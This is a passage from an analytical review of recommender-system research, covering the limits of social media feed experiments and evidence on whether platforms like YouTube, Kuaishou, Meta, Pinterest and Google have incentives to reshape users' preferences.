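The paper compares its simulation to an "existence proof", because the simulation shows that a simple model can produce both findings but not that YouTube works this way. It used only one set of parameters. It also kept users' preferences fixed, so it cannot show whether recommendations create a taste for extreme videos. Later evidence casts doubt on one of the two findings. In the 2024 study, the counterfactual bots that blindly followed YouTube's recommendations did not drift towards the extremes, so there may be less of a paradox to explain on the current version of the site.

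### What the control group shares

An experiment that assigns feeds to individuals measures the difference between two groups that have friends in common, read the same journalists and vote for the same politicians. Suppose ranking has cooled everyone's feelings towards the other party by 6 degrees, 2 because of the order of posts in their own feed and 4 because the people around them have become angrier (these figures are invented). Changing one person's feed can reveal at most the 2 degrees, because the other 4 affect both groups and cancel out.

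*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which researchers measured both the direct effect on users and the indirect effect through their friends. Facebook let some American users announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. This produced about 60,000 extra votes among those users and another 280,000 through their friends, making the total more than five times the direct effect.

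The groups can also affect each other through the recommender's training data, because each version of the recommender learns partly from data that the other version generated. Engineers call the resulting error "symbiosis bias". Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of it in a large test that assigned countries, rather than individuals, to two recommenders, one of which boosted recently published content. In countries with the other recommender, people engaged more with recent content if they tended to consume the same things as people in countries with the boost.

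This is a serious problem for testing the homogenization simulations. In those simulations everyone uses the recommender, so its training data soon consists largely of behaviour it has influenced. If a company tries a new recommender on 1% of users but trains it on everyone's behaviour, 99% of the data comes from people who never used it. The experiment could still detect a feedback loop within each user's own profile, as in the sleep campaign, but a loop that depends on the whole population's data would barely start.

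The ordinary feed can also change partway through an experiment, as Facebook's did in 2020, a problem that Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect that such problems usually make effects look smaller than they are. That seems right for spillovers between similar groups, but it isn't a general rule. If angry posts drive some people away, or prompt others to argue for moderation, the effect on society could be smaller than the sum of the effects on individuals. An experiment's weakness also isn't evidence that the true effect is large.

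### Effects on what people post

Ranking can change which posts exist as well as who sees them. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking rewards some messages and people learn what will spread, which over time changes the information available to everyone. Clementson thinks serious harm to the wider supply of information is compatible with the mixed results about persuasion from the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram and the experiment on X. Both experiments compared people choosing from the same supply, so neither could measure that harm.

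The supply of posts can change even if no one changes what they write. Suppose a site has 20 angry posters and 80 calm ones, and its ranking gives the calm ones so little attention that 10% of those remaining quit each month. After a year, about 23 calm posters are left alongside the 20 angry ones, whose share has risen from 20% to 47%.

Whether this happens on real services is less certain. *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026) analysed more than 3.4 million tweets by candidates in the 2020 and 2022 American elections. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and impeachment got much more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care. But candidates mostly wrote about what voters cared about, and those who gained the most engagement from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them. One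 reason may be that the extra engagement shrank as candidates returned to these subjects.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that people post whatever gets the most engagement. However, candidates need votes as well as attention, so someone who lives off advertising revenue may respond more strongly to engagement. The study also looks at which subjects candidates post about, so it could miss a candidate who starts writing more angrily about health care.

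### Effects that came before the experiment

Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare experiments that remove a feed to a hypothetical study in which long-time users of the language app Duolingo stop using it for a week. They would remain about as fluent as before, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, years of ranked feeds may have left effects that switching the feed off doesn't undo, as the results on X suggest.

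But past exposure could easily be used to explain any null result, so it needs to be tested separately. If this explanation is correct, people new to a ranked feed should change more than established users do.

### How small an effect can an experiment detect?

The experiment on X can illustrate what "no detectable effect" means. If an outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ is √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂). An estimate must be at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. If the true effect were that size, the estimate would fall below the threshold half the time. For researchers to detect an effect 80% of the time, it must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in all.

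| Comparison on X | Group sizes | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the algorithm on | 626 and 580 | 2.8 × √(1/626 + 1/580) = 0.16 s.d. |
| Switching the algorithm off | 1,841 and 1,918 | 2.8 × √(1/1,841 + 1/1,918) = 0.09 s.d. |

These figures are for a simple comparison of averages. Researchers can detect smaller effects by adjusting for what they know about participants, especially their earlier answers to the same questions. Gauthier and colleagues had asked about party loyalty and feelings towards the parties before the experiment. For their index of these answers, the published estimate for switching the algorithm on (−0.004 s.d., *P* = 0.824) implies a standard error of about 0.018, so they could have detected an effect as small as about 0.05 s.d. They measured policy attitudes and views on current news only afterwards, and the confidence interval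 for that index implies a detectable effect of about 0.12 s.d.

A simple comparison of the larger pair of groups would miss a true effect as small as 0.03 standard deviations about 85% of the time. Detecting it with 80% power would take roughly 17,400 people in each group.

An effect of 0.03 s.d. is tiny for one person over seven weeks, but whether it matters in the long run depends on whether it accumulates. If every seven weeks added another 0.03 and none of it faded, the total would reach about 0.22 s.d. in a year. If half the total faded in each period, it would never exceed 0.03/(1 − 0.5), or 0.06 s.d. A single seven-week experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, but it can rule out large effects within seven weeks. A simulation of the same users over the same period should therefore not produce large effects either.

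Statistically significant results from small experiments with low power also tend to be overestimates, because only a large estimate will reach significance. The 0.12 s.d. shift in opinions on X may therefore be larger than the true effect.

### Experiments that could narrow the gap

Researchers could randomize whole communities, so that most of a person's contacts get the same feed. Social media companies already test some features this way, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment on Reddit that used its separate forums. The estimates are less precise, however, because people in the same community resemble each other. If each community has *m* members and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 100,000 people in 200 communities of 500 and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 11, and the smallest detectable effect rises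 from 0.018 to 0.059 s.d. The loss of precision could be worth accepting if friends multiply the effect as much as they did in the voting experiment.

To study feedback loops, researchers would also have to separate the recommenders' training data. Brennan and colleagues simulated experiments in which each recommender learned only from its own users. This reduced symbiosis bias, but recommenders perform worse with less data, and one recommender's performance may drop more than the other's.

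Studying new users would reduce the problem of past exposure. A service could randomly assign people a ranked or chronological feed when they join, survey them regularly for a year or two, and then switch some of them to the other feed. This would test whether effects build up and whether they last after the switch. But people who join an established service now may differ from those who joined ten years ago, and many will have used ranked feeds elsewhere.

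Most of these designs need a company's help unless the platform is open. On Bluesky, outsiders can build feeds that people use instead of the standard one. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) compare this approach with six others, including simulations, browser extensions and experiments run by platforms. They judge it unusual in combining a realistic setting with a good deal of independence and control. Researchers can change the recommender itself, while a browser extension can only alter its output.

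*Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a personalized Bluesky feed of academic papers that its creators designed to support randomized experiments. Because researchers run the feed themselves, they could in principle keep it going for years and decide which data each version learns from. They still can't isolate its users from everyone else on Bluesky, and people have to choose to join. Readers of academic papers are also an unusual group for studying polarization, so testing for it would require a feed that ordinary users want to read for news.

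## How large is the incentive to reshape users?

Field experiments have mostly found that recommenders have small effects on what people want and believe. But a tiny change in each person could be worth a lot to a company with a billion users, and a large change could be worth nothing. The strength of the incentive depends on four questions:

1. How far can the recommender move its users?
2. Does moving them improve its score?
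3. Can its training detect the improvement?
4. Is the improvement large compared with what the recommender could gain by predicting better?

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if reshaping users would improve the system's score, and revealed only if training would also lead the system to reshape them.

### Moving users and knowing them

The table shows how much log loss, the measure of error for predicted clicks, would change in four cases. In the first three, the recommender already predicts each user's true probability of clicking, so the loss changes only because the users change. In the fourth, the users stay the same. Half click with probability 0.3 and half with 0.7, and the loss changes because the recommender learns which users are in each half and stops predicting 0.5 for everyone.

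| Change | Loss before | Loss after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users move from 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.693 | 0.688 | −0.005 |
| Users move from 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.500 | 0.423 | −0.078 |
| Users move from 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.056 | 0.098 | +0.042 |
| Recommender learns who clicks at 0.3 and who at 0.7 | 0.693 | 0.611 | −0.082 |

Raising a user's click probability, *p*, from 0.80 to 0.85 reduces entropy more than 15 times as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.55, because the slope of the entropy curve, ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), is zero at 0.5 and gets steeper towards either end. Below 0.5 the slope is positive, so users become harder to predict as they click more. Since people engage with very few of the posts they see, a recommender rewarded only for accuracy would do better if it discouraged them from clicking.

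Russell's argument works better if the recommender changes which things people click on, not how often they click. Suppose a user clicks on 5% of posts whatever the subject, which gives a loss of 0.199. She then becomes obsessed with one subject in ten and clicks on 41% of posts about it, but only 1% of the rest. If her feed stays the same, she still clicks on 5% of posts overall, but the loss falls to 0.118. The recommender can also fill her feed with posts about that subject and get 41 clicks per 100 posts instead of 5. The loss then rises to 0.677, because each click is almost as uncertain as a coin flip, but a company that makes its money from clicks would accept that.

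Carroll and colleagues suggest that a service might benefit from changing its users' preferences because strong preferences can produce more engagement than neutral ones, and because the service may have more content for some tastes than for others.

Smaller changes in taste seem less valuable to a service than better prediction. Suppose half of its users click on 70% of the comedies and 30% of the dramas they are shown, and the other half do the reverse. If the service shows everyone comedies, it gets 50 clicks per 100 recommendations. Raising everyone's click rate on comedies by five percentage points would increase that to 55, while learning each user's preference and recommending accordingly would increase it to 70.

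But the service can make that second gain only once. A recommender with years of data has probably made most of the easy improvements in prediction already, so the remaining gain depends on how much better its predictions could still get. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence of room for improvement in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*. They gave language models summaries of the last ten videos a person had watched and asked them to reorder the 30 videos in YouTube's sidebar. Across 9,848 viewing sessions, the models did better than YouTube at giving high positions to videos like the one the person watched next. YouTube may not have been aiming for similarity, though, so this doesn't establish that its predictions of engagement were poor.

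### Changed opinions on X

A recommender can change people without making them easier to predict. When Gauthier and colleagues switched some X users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, the users' opinions on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump moved closer to an even split. This would make each person's opinion harder to predict from the group average alone, as measured by expected log loss.

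| Outcome | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Loss, chronological | Loss, algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 0.495 | 0.565 |
| Unfavourable to Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 0.637 | 0.676 |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 0.279 | 0.361 |
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 0.542 | 0.470 |

Only the last outcome became easier to predict, and it is also the one closest to X's commercial interests. But most of these figures come from survey answers, and none measure the clicks and replies that X's recommender predicts.

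Averages can also hide changes that make individuals easier to predict. Gauthier and colleagues found signs that the effect on views of the investigations into Trump was concentrated among his more loyal supporters. Suppose these supporters are a quarter of users, and the algorithm raises their chance of calling the investigations unacceptable from 60% to 82% without affecting anyone else. The overall share rises by 5.5 points, about as much as in the experiment. A forecaster who could identify these supporters would predict their views better, with a loss of 0.471 instead of 0.673.

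### Measuring a company's power over its users

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a company can move people. Let *z*(*u*) be user *u*'s current behaviour and *z*_f(*u*) their behaviour if the company took some action *f*, such as introducing a new recommender. For each possible action, take the expected distance between the two and average it over all *N* users. The company's performative power is the largest average that any available action would produce:

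P = max over *f* of (1/*N*) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_f(*u*))].

For example, suppose the behaviour of interest is how many hours a week people spend watching radical videos. If the most influential algorithm available would change this by two hours for half of the users and not at all for the rest, the company's performative power is one hour.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little power has little to gain from steering its users. They compare a company that trains its model on existing data with one that chooses whichever model will do best after users have reacted to it. The second company's expected loss is at most 4*L*P lower, where *L* is the most that the loss can change when behaviour changes by one unit and P is the company's power. Any model leaves users within P of their current behaviour, so the populations that two models produce are at most 2P apart, and a given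 model's loss differs by at most 2*L*P between them. The proof uses this last bound twice, which gives 4*L*P.

The limit is too loose to show how strong the incentive is in practice. If the loss is squared error and only clicks change, *L* is 1, because gaining or losing a click changes the squared error by at most 1. A company that could change just 2% of clicks might then gain up to 4 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.08. In the earlier example, learning which users click with probability 0.3 and which with probability 0.7 would reduce squared error by only 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. So the theorem doesn't rule out that even a company with very little power would gain more by steering users than by predicting them better.

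The measure applies to creators as well as viewers. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a platform could make videos' popularity easier to predict by rewarding creators for making consistent videos. In their simple market model, a monopolist has the most power when it can personalize its decisions, and two companies offering perfect substitutes can end up with none. Social networks are poor substitutes for each other if all of a user's friends are on one of them.

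In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used an experiment to estimate this kind of power for search engines. Over five months, more than 80 people made about 57,000 searches with a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of the results. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than 50%. Combining a lower position with added advertisements or shopping boxes reduced clicks by 66%.

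That is a great deal of power over clicks, but not over tastes. Someone who tends to click on the top result will do the same tomorrow when a different result is at the top. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of this research, points out that the concept can apply to any outcome, so researchers could use it to measure how a recommender changes what people later choose from an identical list. That would be much better evidence of whether it has reshaped them.

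### How far ahead recommenders look

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), by researchers at Google and YouTube, reports that most practical recommenders focused on immediate engagement, which doesn't count any gain from changing what users click on later. By then, some companies had begun to use reinforcement learning to account for later responses. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a Facebook system that replaced older methods for some notifications and retrained every day on the results of its own decisions.

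Facebook's engineers also built a tool to check whether a problem was suitable for reinforcement learning. It tested whether the system's actions changed anything recorded about the user that affected the reward. If they didn't, the system had nothing to gain from considering the later effects of its actions. This is close to testing whether the system can change users and whether doing so would improve its score, though the recorded change could be as simple as the user having received a notification that morning.

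Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, tested a way to account for later user behavior in a Meta system that auctions places for recommendations such as advertisements. It estimated how many "conversions", such as purchases or subscriptions, would follow over about two weeks if the system showed a user a particular item now. In effect, each day's delay reduced a conversion's value by a fifth, so one that came a week later counted 21% as much as an immediate one. The engineers ignored anything beyond 15 days and limited the long-run estimate to 8% of an item's score.

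In a six-week test with about 40 million people in each group, conversions rose by 4% to 10%. Xu and colleagues write that a good system increases later conversions by "transitioning users to states with a higher propensity to convert". This sounds like Russell's argument, but a user's "state" includes everything the system knows about them. Someone who has just learned that a product exists may be more likely to buy it next week without any change in taste.

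YouTube has gone further and put such a system into general use. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, report that it launched on the page where people watch videos, then on the homepage and in Shorts. For each video, the system estimates how much more satisfaction will follow if the user clicks on it than if they leave the list. It then multiplies this by

chance of a click / (chance of a click + chance of leaving).

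Suppose a user who looks at one video has a 10% chance of clicking and a 10% chance of leaving, and a click is worth 3 points of later satisfaction. The video's score is the chance of a click divided by the combined chance of clicking or leaving, times the value of a click, which gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Another video has a 6% chance of a click, worth 2.4 points, and a 2% chance of making the user leave. It scores 0.75 × 2.4 = 1.8 and ranks higher. If the first video would also make the user more interested in similar ones, its estimate of later satisfaction could include that gain. But the system trains on records from the past few days, so the estimate would leave out any gain that took months to appear.

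The first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%. A better model of when users click or leave added another 0.66%.

Cai, Zuo and colleagues trained a recommender at the Chinese video service Kuaishou to shorten the time before users next opened the app (*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, 2023). This reward takes hours or days to arrive, and events outside the app also affect it. For each request, the system sets eight weights that determine how much predicted viewing time, likes, comments and other responses count in the choice of videos. It can learn that giving comments more weight brings certain users back sooner, but it can't directly pick a particular video for its effect on someone's tastes. After 100 days, people opened the app 0.45% more often than under the old method, and the number of daily users was 0.2%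 higher.

Small gains like these are valuable to large companies. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that another Kuaishou system raised weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper describes a gain of 0.02% as highly significant, reflecting millions of additional active users. Millions seems too high, since 0.02% of a billion people is 200,000, but even that would be a substantial audience.

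### Stand-ins for the long term

Not all platforms train their recommenders over long horizons. According to Wu and colleagues, Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou have mostly used a formula to combine short-term predictions and tuned its weights. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), from Pinterest, says that many methods still put immediate engagement ahead of retention.

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, explain that Pinterest doesn't optimize directly for return visits because there is little data on them, they happen late and it is hard to tell which recommendation caused them. Reinforcement learning also remains difficult to use at this scale. Pinterest instead rewards its recommendation system for behaviour that tends to precede return visits, such as users saving images after following a chain of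 related ones. Its engineers call such a chain a "rabbit hole", and the system favours recommendations that start a productive one. Pinterest now uses these rewards in its main feed, related images, search and notifications.

Wang and colleagues chose the rewards partly by studying people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% became regular users over the following two weeks. Given one person who became a regular and one who didn't, a model with data on what each had done on a given day could tell which was which 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The evidence for these rewards is partly correlational, because people who save many images may be the ones who would have returned anyway. A recommender trained on these rewards might get better at finding people's existing interests without creating new ones.

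Even when a recommender's predictions look only one step ahead, a company can select for longer-term effects when it chooses between versions of the recommender. Krueger and colleagues found that comparing programs and copying the best ones could reward changes to the environment that ordinary training ignored. Kuaishou used a similar method before its new system, trying different ranking weights and moving towards those that worked best. If one version of a recommender makes users keener during a six-week test, the company may adopt it without knowing why it did better. But YouTube tested its new system for only about a week at a time, which would favour changes that take effect quickly.

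### How Google measured what its ads taught people

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe a clear case of a company, Google, measuring a lasting change in its users and acting on it. People who see poor ads in Google's search results may learn to ignore ads in general, which the researchers call "ads blindness". Good ads can have the opposite effect, "ads sightedness".

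A simple comparison can't isolate this learning, because people who see different ads will click at different rates even if they have learned nothing. So the researchers showed two groups different ads for a long period, then showed both the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had seen before. Most of the experiments on social media feeds lack this final stage.

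To track the change as it happened, each day they also showed the new ads to a freshly drawn group of people who otherwise saw the ordinary ads. This one-day group saw the same kind of ads that day as the long-term group but without the same history, so a difference in clicking measured what the long-term group had learned.

People's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly along an exponential curve. Suppose clicking eventually falls by 10%, and the first half of that fall takes 30 days (these figures are invented). Clicking would be down by only 1.5% after a week and by 8.75% after 90 days, so a week-long test would miss most of the effect. Google's studies usually lasted about three months.

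In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report that the effects depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on before, including the quality of the pages the ads linked to. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to account for an ad's long-term impact. It also halved the number of ads in mobile search over two years, which the researchers say benefited both users and the business.

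In this case, Google could influence its users, the change in them affected its income, and the gain was large enough to act on. But Google needed specially designed experiments to find this out. The incentive led it to show people fewer and better ads, so a company that considers its influence on users doesn't necessarily treat them worse.

Google also had a commercial reason in this case to prefer users who were harder to predict. If people learn to ignore ads and their click rate falls from 2% to 1%, log loss falls from 0.098 to 0.056, but the company loses half its clicks. However, the experiments concerned a habit of clicking on ads, and people may be much slower to change their political opinions or their taste in music. The researchers also tracked users through browser cookies, so they could lose track of people who deleted their cookies.

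### Has anyone tested whether users become more predictable?

No published study seems to have directly tested whether a real recommender made its users easier to predict. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) says that "only a tiny amount of work" has addressed predictability in recommender systems. It cites a study of shoppers whose choice of merchants was less predictable in the short run than in the long run, but that result doesn't compare shoppers with and without a recommender.

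The method in *Measuring the Predictability of Recommender Systems using Structural Complexity Metrics* (Abeliuk, Campos and colleagues, 2024) could help. It measures the complexity of the record of which users chose which items, using the errors that result from altering some of the entries. Simpler records are easier to predict. But a record can become simpler because a service shows everyone the same things, so comparing old and new records wouldn't be enough to show that the users had changed.

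The Spotify podcast experiment came closer to a direct test, since personalized recommendations reduced the entropy of people's listening. But Holtz and colleagues measured diversity and did not test how well a forecaster could predict each listener.

To test properly whether recommenders make people easier to predict, researchers would randomly assign people to different recommenders for several months, then offer everyone the same randomly chosen items. They would train a separate forecasting model for each group on equal amounts of data from this final stage and compare the models' errors on new choices. Offering the same items would remove the effect of what each recommender shows, and equal amounts of data would prevent one group from seeming more predictable just because its model had more training data. The researchers would also have to report how often people clicked, since a group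 that had lost interest in everything would be very easy to predict.

### Weak incentive or short-sighted training?

The small effects in field experiments may mean that there is little to gain from reshaping users. If months of a different feed barely change what people want, trying to change their tastes would mean giving up clicks now for a small and uncertain return. Long-horizon training at YouTube and Kuaishou fits this view. The reported gains were below 1% and include every benefit of looking ahead, such as introducing someone to a series with many more episodes, so any part that came from changing tastes must have been smaller still. Meta's gains were larger, but advertising can increase later purchases just by informing people.

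The alternative is that the incentive is stronger but current training rarely detects it. Most field experiments test recommenders that nobody designed to change users, whereas performative power depends on the largest effect a company could have. Targeted changes can have more effect than general ones, as the experiment with hostile posts on X suggests. It remains uncertain whether showing such posts is profitable, but experiments with ordinary feed changes probably underestimate how much a company could change its users.

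Companies can also detect much smaller effects than outside researchers. With 40 million people in each group, as in Meta's test, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 × √(2/40,000,000), or about 0.0006 standard deviations. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations, which most academic experiments would miss, is nearly 50 times as large. An influence too weak to be detected in published research could therefore still determine which version of a recommender a company keeps.

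There is a fairly good case that the incentive is weak over days or weeks, because companies have trained for gains on that scale and reported modest improvements. The case is much weaker over years, because a system that ignores everything after 15 days would miss the benefit of a taste that takes a year to develop, however large. Xu and colleagues were already trying windows of up to 60 days in 2023. If companies extend the window and the gains keep growing, they could test whether users have changed by returning everyone to the same recommender for a while, as Google did with its ads. Any extra engagement from better choices of what to show would then disappear, while any from changes in the users would remain, at least for a time.
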